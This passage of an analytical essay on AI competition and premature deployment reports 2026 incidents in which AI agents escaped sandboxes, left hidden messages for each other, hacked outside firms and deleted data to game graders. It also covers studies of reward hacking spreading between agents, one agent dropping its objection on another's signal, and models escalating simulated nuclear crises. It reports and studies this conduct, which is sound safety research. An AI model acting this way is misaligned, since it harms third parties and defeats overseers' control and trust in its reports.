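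Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 race model, weighed the effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, because useful technology would spread faster. In the longer term, sharing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI was arriving, and the winner might then be whoever skipped every precaution that caused a delay. But openness also makes it less likely that one small group will control the technology. He thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals would be beneficial in nearly every respect.

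Bostrom also pointed out that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today gain from getting AI's benefits sooner, even at some extra risk, because many of them would otherwise die before those benefits arrive. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept a long delay for a small gain in safety.

The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when the model is well behind the leader, because people have had some time to learn what such models can do, and another one adds little to what criminals can already download. The case is weakest for a new frontier model with dangerous abilities that nobody has fully tested, because a developer that discovers a problem after publishing the weights can do nothing about it. The best freely available models are currently well behind the leader, but that might change if a developer with a leading model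 decided to publish it.

### What distribution does to the race

If the leader's closest rival steals the weights, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get them running. Distillation and leaked methods shorten the lead by less. In the 2013 model with public information and maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6 and stay ahead, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If a leak halves the lead, the risk rises to 70 per cent.

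The leader may soon get ahead again, because a thief who has the current model may not know how to build the next one. This becomes less likely as models get better at AI research, since a stolen model could then help build its own successor. Rivals can already get some of this help by using the leader's model, without stealing it. Anthropic says that Alibaba, besides distilling Claude, used it to develop training environments and study new model designs.

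Stafford and colleagues found that a follower can become less dangerous as it catches up, because it can then deploy a version that it understands better. A follower that catches up by stealing a model probably misses most of that benefit, because it gets the performance without the years of work that might have taught it where the system fails.

Distributing a model also adds competitors, but fewer than the number of copies. Most people who download it have no chance of training a better one, so although they may misuse it, they do not threaten the leader's position. The race intensifies mainly when large companies and states get the model, because they have enough chips and researchers to build on it.

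Leaks could also reduce the pressure to race if every advance reached every rival within weeks, because being first would be worth little and developers would have less reason to cut corners. But actual leaks are slow, partial and unequal, and a developer that expects to lose its lead gradually may prefer to use it while it lasts.

When a model spreads, the leading developer also loses the ability to withdraw it. In the June shutdown, Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in a few hours because nobody else was supposed to have the weights. If a copy had been circulating, the order would have stopped only law-abiding users. Similarly, if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, switching off Fable 5 could not remove what K3 had learned from it.

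A developer that cannot recall a dangerous model has to defend against it. The best defence may be a newer, more capable system, and the developer would then have a reason to deploy that system before finishing its tests. Even a developer with no wish to race for customers or prestige would face this pressure.

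## How could using a system too early cause a catastrophe?

A developer that rushes out a new system, whether to beat a rival or to defend against a stolen model, has only weak evidence that the system is safe. This can lead to catastrophe only if someone gives the system access to something important, a fault that the tests missed appears, and the harm spreads before anyone stops it. Who can stop it depends on whether the system is used for AI research inside the developer, released commercially, or deployed in critical infrastructure or the military.

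### Inside the developer

The company that builds a new model is usually its first user. Its staff have the model write software, run experiments and help train its successor, often before customers know it exists. Internal use can be the most consequential of the four settings because the most capable models work there, close to the weights, the training code and large amounts of computing power. A customer can discard a bad answer, but if a model puts a subtle fault into its successor's training, the fault may turn up in everything the company builds afterwards.

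In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on exercises it can pass by cheating, and safety tests fail to detect that it has learned to cheat. Because rivals are close, staff study the model for a week instead of a month before using it to help train its successor. The model cuts corners in ways that raise its scores, and the successor learns to do the same more skillfully. By the time someone notices, the company may depend on these models for the research needed to correct them.

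Some evidence supports the start of this story. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use, some because they were broken and others because they rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated at or could cheat at. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far. The experiment supports the link between faulty training and reckless behaviour, but nobody has publicly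 documented the later steps, in which a model passes a fault to its successor through its own research.

Internal use is also the least visible, because no customers can complain and outsiders have no product to examine. Employees and automated monitors have to notice any faults, and only the company's managers can readily stop the work. Even the managers may struggle to keep up. By early April, Anthropic's use of autonomous agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had outgrown its usual methods of monitoring and controlling access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the same shift across the industry, with risks now emerging earlier, during development.

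### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents combined capable models, reduced safeguards and real computers, as internal use often does, and they are much better documented than internal use. They are not strictly premature application, because a test is not consequential work.

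The most serious incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI was running hacking exercises on several models, mainly a research model it never intended to release. Many copies of the model ran as separate agents. OpenAI meant them to work alone and offline, but they used flaws in a shared software service to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

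| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others during training |
| Late May | An agent gets onto the internet, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and the security team begins repairs |
| 8 July | The agents regain internet access and restore their message board |
| 11–12 July | They break into Hugging Face and expand their access |
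| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first message to the decisive alert, although some staff had seen warning signs within about two weeks. The leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and they let the tests resume.

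The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They were trying to cheat on the 898 exercises. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of these, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed during the attack. Most agents already had an answer that would have satisfied OpenAI's grading software, so the attack gained them nothing. They carried on because they had read online about a stricter version of the grader.

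Some agents refused to take part. One paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be unauthorised. Its objection was right, but it continued after an agent it didn't know posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's customers had better protection than its own test environment. The company later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning many of its models write out as they work, but it had not turned this monitoring on for these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew about the break-in.

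Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, at what it called significant cost. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached outside testers within nine days of the report, so the pause evidently did not delay every release for long.

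OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

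Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed anything.

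Such behaviour is easy to miss because it is rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though it missed some runs that it should have included. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by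 luck, since it usually kept going in re-runs. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A company's first account of an incident is therefore best treated as provisional. METR is now investigating these cases independently.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service during testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular also ran. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed login details in the others (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

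None of these companies has named competition as a cause. Anthropic came closest when it admitted that it was making training exercises faster than it could check them. A company in a race might do this, but Anthropic did not attribute the pace to its rivals. Meta released its statement on the same day that it previewed a coding tool to compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to WUWM (2026), a public radio station. The timing shows that Meta was competing, but it does not explain why the test went wrong. Irregular's exercises are a simpler explanation for the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. One supplier's setup exposed three competitors to the same fault, which could have happened at almost any pace.

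Such faults are likely to get harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

### Commercial release

Once a model is on sale, far more people can spot its faults. Users complain, researchers probe it, and rivals publicise its mistakes. The developer can also withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did in June.

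A system released too early could have faults that are too rare to appear in testing but cause frequent failures once it is widely used. If a system completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in every 330 tasks. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests.) A product that handles 10 million tasks a day could pass such a test and still fail 30,000 times a day. Most of those failures would hurt nobody. A catastrophe would require a fault that does great damage each time or affects many customers at once because they have all connected the same model to their software and bank accounts. Even withdrawing the model within hours might not prevent the damage.

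This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but often they do not. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the Microsoft search chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Even a thousand short test conversations would have shown almost nothing about how the chatbot would behave in a long one.

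Regulators could in principle stop a bad release, but they depend heavily on what companies tell them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had complied, and that the dispute was partly about wording in the company's Preparedness Framework that OpenAI considered ambiguous. State officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating. In May the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, but the announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026).

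### Critical infrastructure

A power company or hospital is more likely than an ordinary customer to test a system before relying on it, but it finds the system harder to give up afterwards. It may lay off the staff who did the work by hand, or let their skills fade. If a fault then appears in conditions that the tests did not cover, the operator has to choose between a system it no longer trusts and manual work that it lacks the skilled staff to do. The harm would be largest if many operators had bought the same system, because a single fault could affect them all at once.

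Narayanan and Kapoor describe a medical tool that went through the first part of this sequence. The software company Epic sold hospitals a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The system took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospital staff could still examine patients themselves, which limited the damage. Operators who can't directly check what a system is missing, such as an engineer watching hundreds of substations through one screen, would be less likely to notice its failures.

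Yet Narayanan and Kapoor think that sudden, widespread adoption in such places is unlikely. They studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Regulation and the difficulty of testing complex models hold adoption back. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each step onto real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Institutions also adapt when automation causes trouble. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

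Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to doubt stories in which AI runs every power grid within a year of its invention. It is weaker when AI enters infrastructure indirectly. For example, a supplier may use AI agents to rewrite software that a hospital already runs, and the hospital might never treat this as adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The incidents of 2026 count against that, because Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's research model. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect anyone from a system that its developer is still testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe.

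### Military use

Armed forces also have reasons to be careful, because an unreliable weapon endangers its owner. War weakens those reasons by making delay dangerous. A commander who would reject a poorly tested system in peacetime may accept it if the alternative is to lose ground that day.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply this idea to conflicts such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. Time pressure and shortages favour whatever works soonest. If safety measures make a system slower, less capable or less autonomous, armies at war may choose systems without them. Long wars also wear down governments, which may then let AI take over intelligence and administrative work that they no longer have enough people to do. If that AI were misaligned, it would gain information and power that it would not otherwise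 have had, and hardly anyone could check on it.

Kempkey and colleagues also consider how such wars might lead to conflict between great powers or to catastrophic terrorism, but they call the route to loss of control the most speculative of the three. They don't put numbers on it because figures would suggest false precision. The effect of haste depends on how much safety measures actually reduce performance, and an army may prefer a predictable system to a slightly faster one. AI might even improve oversight by helping people monitor a war. The argument also requires the people fighting smaller wars to have AI capable enough to escape control, and Kempkey and colleagues don't forecast when that might happen.

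The American strikes on Iran are the clearest recent case of AI in a fast-moving war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign, a US strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site Focus. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

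It is much less clear why the school was on the target list. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported that Maven had recommended the site. The officials also blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them because AI is only one of the causes listed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.

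The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not. It opened an independent investigation in March. A related intelligence review was delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that American lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

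Old data can lead to deadly mistakes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed partly on outdated maps. AI may have changed the pace of targeting in Iran. If an analyst needs an hour to check one target, checking 1,000 in a day takes 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army without enough analysts has to check targets less carefully or strike fewer of them. So even if Petraeus is right, a human decision would be a weak safeguard if the person had only a minute or two to make it.

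The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, but this gradual introduction did not guarantee careful use on the first day of a war. The case is evidence that haste can make human checks fail, though not that the AI was misaligned. The same haste would endanger far more people if commanders had to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun.

The analysts, lawyers and officers who see the target beforehand are best placed to stop a bad strike. Outsiders usually learn of it only after people have died, and the developer of the underlying model may see nothing. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web.

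### The case for early, limited release

Waiting has a serious drawback because some faults appear only in use. Anthropic's audits missed the recklessness that its models later showed, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Another month of the same audits might have missed it too. On this view, developers should let a few people use a system early, under close supervision, and learn from its mistakes while they are small, much as the second firm in Choi and colleagues' model learns from the first.

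In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Mythos, too good at hacking for general release and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. According to Fortune, the programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders secure important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

The testing incidents also support the argument to some extent, because they did limited damage and changed how several organisations behaved. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic looked for similar cases and found them. After agents acted against real people during one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening its controls (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In Anthropic's simulation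 of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do severe harm about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

But 30 per cent is still high, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real one. Mythos 5 had made the same claim about the real internet, and its written reasoning misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tried on the case. A developer can learn from early release about faults that it can recognise when they occur, but much less about a system that behaves well whenever the stakes seem low.

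Limiting a system's release also does not ensure that an accident will be small. The model behind the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Limiting the number of users works well when harm grows with that number, but badly for a system that can spread through networks by itself.

Developers also need time to learn from one release before the next, and competition leaves them little. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents. Google released four models in less time than that in the autumn.

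## What could happen when several powerful AI systems compete?

If powerful models spread and people deploy them early, many will run at once, some for rival owners and some perhaps for nobody. Critch and Krueger expect one powerful system to become many even without leaks. The danger depends on whom the systems serve and whether they or their owners can reach agreements.

### Who is competing

States could use AI systems against each other. Even if each system followed its orders perfectly, many people could die because the states' aims conflict. AI makes war more likely if it gives leaders bad advice or less time to think, or makes them fear that a rival's systems will soon be unbeatable.

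Misaligned systems could compete on their own behalf. One might need computing power that another was using, or face replacement by a newer version with different goals. It could fight its rivals, as in some scenarios about competing superhuman AIs, or join them against the people who could switch them all off.

Ordinary AI agents can do damage without having harmful goals. Thousands of them might trade, write software or manage networks, and their reactions to one another could escalate even if each agent responds sensibly. The Flash Crash of 2010 is an early example, although the trading programs of the time were far simpler than today's agents.

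Better alignment would remove most of the danger from misaligned systems, but it would not stop a war between two states whose AI systems obey them. It also would not guarantee that agents that behave well alone will do so when they interact.

### Why AI systems might arm

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that rivalry would push almost any ambitious AI system to arm itself, even one that wanted the best for people. They start from the idea that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. If a system's goal covers the whole world, anyone who could stop it is an obstacle, including its owners, governments, rival developers and other AI systems. To overcome them, it would need weapons, by which they mean anything that can kill an opponent or change its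 will without negotiation. A system with more modest goals would face the same pressure, because without weapons it would lose to rivals that had prepared for conflict.

Two AI systems that both want to help people could still come into conflict if they disagree about how. They could merge, or one could switch itself off, but only if each trusted the other's account of its goals. They might show each other their code, but a dishonest system could show fake code. Without proof, they might settle into a cold war, each building weapons so that the other could not shut it down by force. Because both value human lives, each could threaten people to put pressure on the other. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe how such a standoff could collapse by accident, with cyberattacks escalating within minutes or even milliseconds. People could die even if neither system targeted them, because the computers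 that run AI are often close to where people live.

The argument holds only if several systems are similarly strong, because one that was far ahead might win without much of a fight. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the first teams to finish close together. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed within a year, they would finish about eight hours apart, though Turchin and Denkenberger concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general AI. Even with a gap of hours, rivals would stay level only if the first system improved slowly.

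It also assumes that the systems' goals have no limits, which is harder to defend. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that a limited goal can lead to aggression too. But the agents did not try to disable rival systems, so the case is not evidence of an arms race.

Many companies would like unlimited profits, but they seldom raise armies, because courts and police protect them from their rivals and would punish them for attacking. An AI system running on its owners' computers is in much the same position as long as they control it. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that have escaped and for systems that serve states, which have no police force above them. Turchin and Denkenberger give another reason to worry about states. A system that cooperates with its owners need not spend effort escaping, so it should outpace one that rebels. The owners most eager to help it gain power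 over others are probably armed forces.

Heavily armed rivals usually avoid war, though, so a reason to arm is not yet a reason to fight.

### Why rivals fight when both lose by it

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a bargaining model to explain why rivals sometimes fail to reach one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to conflict between AI systems and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but the reasoning also applies to conflict between two AI systems, or between two states that rely on them.

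Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the fighting does 0.1 of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the weaker one. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

This range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Both sides can avoid the damage by agreeing, whereas in Tan's model of deployment, a worse disaster restrains neither side because each expects its rival to deploy anyway.

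No deal is possible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. Suppose the stronger side puts its chance at 60 per cent and the weaker side puts its own at 70 per cent. After allowing for the costs of conflict, the stronger side wants at least 0.5 and the weaker side at least 0.6, but there is only 1 to divide. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

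Even two sides that agree about the odds may fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent from the next period onwards. A war now would settle the division for good, and its damage would last, so the weaker side would get 0.3 in every period. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 now. From the next period, its rival could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and would therefore leave it at most 0.2. Over the current period and n later ones, war gives the weaker side

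0.3(1 + n)

and peace gives it at most

1 + 0.2n.

War is better for an AI system if it cares about more than seven later periods. If its rival took everything as soon as it could, caring about three later periods would be enough.

A permanent 60–40 split would be better than war for both sides, giving the stronger side 0.6 instead of 0.5 and the weaker side 0.4 instead of 0.3. The stronger side might sincerely offer it. But once its chance of winning had risen to 90 per cent, it could demand more, because nothing would force it to keep its promise.

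The size of the jump matters. If the stronger side's chance rose only to 80 per cent, a later deal could still leave the weaker side 0.3 per period, as much as it would get from war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rivals can bargain through gradual shifts, and he considers sudden ones among the most dangerous. AI could cause sudden shifts if new abilities appear abruptly as models grow, or if AI systems start improving their own successors.

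A weak misaligned system might attack early because a rival could take control while it waited. In a hypothetical case, a system has a 2 per cent chance of seizing control now. In a year its chance of defeating humanity would be 10 per cent, but any of nine equally strong rivals might take control instead, which would reduce its own chance to about 1 per cent. It therefore does better to act now, although it will almost certainly fail. Competition among many systems might produce a series of failed attacks that warned people of the danger, whereas a system without rivals could wait until it was ready.

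### Why AI makes bargains harder

Commanders can judge an enemy's AI less reliably than its conventional forces, where they can count tanks and study earlier wars. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. A war fought mainly over networks and data would have few precedents, and AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly outside the conditions of their training. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and this uncertainty makes a bluff harder to expose.

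Some of these worries are weaker when AI systems face each other. People and AI may interpret the same evidence differently, but two systems trained on similar data might well agree about who would win.

Two AI systems might also find it easier to keep a war limited than people and an AI system would. Goldstein illustrates the difficulty of limiting a war with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that limits the war alone gets 0, and its opponent gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, help create that confidence, but they work best when both sides have the same things to lose. People have cities and civilians, and an AI system may have neither. Two AI systems would at least both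 have data centres, and each could spare the other's.

Some of the most useful deals between any two rivals are hard to enforce because they would change which side is stronger. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a limit on self-improvement. A system that accepts either becomes weaker, and so less able to make the other side keep its part of the bargain. Two states negotiating a limit on AI research would face the same difficulty if the limit held one back more than the other.

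### Could fear of falling behind start a war?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China could lead to war by making the balance of power uncertain or by making it seem about to shift. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, and both might expect to win.

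A state might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find its missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

They also give good reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, which would also weaken the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country to prevent something that looked harmless.

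The bargaining example helps show why nuclear weapons matter so much here. The weaker side fights because war costs it only 0.1. If war cost it 0.5, fighting would be worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and it would prefer peace even if it expected to get nothing later. A preventive war between nuclear powers makes sense only to a side that thinks it can avoid most of the damage, or that considers defeat far worse than losing the prize.

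Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. They acknowledge that AI might instead help keep the peace by monitoring arms agreements, reducing misunderstandings and perhaps enabling states to make binding promises. Binding promises would solve the problem of the 60–40 split, but nobody has shown how AI would make them possible.

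### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and informed only that model.

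| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, so these percentages represent one all-out war by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's wars resulted from accidents, although it had already chosen an extreme option each time. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats and other signals, not the use of nuclear weapons.

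No model made even a minimal concession in any game. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, though the scenarios also differed between the two sets of games. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore be aggressive in another.

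In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. This fits the bargaining model, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

Other war games have been calmer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and avoided war, and they avoided it again after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

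*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lets players only attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game, which makes it close to a preemption game. In games that ended in war, the war began after an average of only 0.5 peaceful periods when there were extra players and 1.7 when the game had a known end. Both averages were higher than in the basic game, where some of the models' reasoning favoured striking first as a precaution and some favoured trying to keep the peace.

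Governments are more likely to use AI for advice than to hand it control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will decide whether to use them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) therefore asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and most of these recommendations were threats. Seven of the eight models recommended a threat or strike most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, with the options in a different order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, so a leader who asked once would not know how firm the advice was.

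Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to say directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. But launching wins the academic game outright, so a model that launches may just be playing well.

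All these experiments differ greatly from a real crisis between powerful AI systems. Payne's models faced an opponent, but their roles, options and scenarios were written for a game. Jensen and colleagues used more realistic questions, but their models never faced an opponent whose choices depended on theirs. No lives were at stake in either study, and the models were older than the best ones of late 2026. The models' inconsistent answers are a more useful warning than any particular rate of nuclear use, because an adviser whose advice changes when someone rephrases the question is dangerous even if it is usually cautious.

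### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents working for the same side can also make each other behave worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

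When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

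Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task.

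Warnings worked best when they came early. Despite a warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the system had already accepted a cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

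About 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude's result may not hold for other tasks, since another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

The agents were teammates with nothing important at stake, so the study provides little evidence about war between AI systems. It is much more relevant to the danger from ordinary agents, and it is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do in a group. In the Hugging Face attack, too, one agent dropped its objection when another told it to go ahead.

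### Can rival systems keep each other in check?

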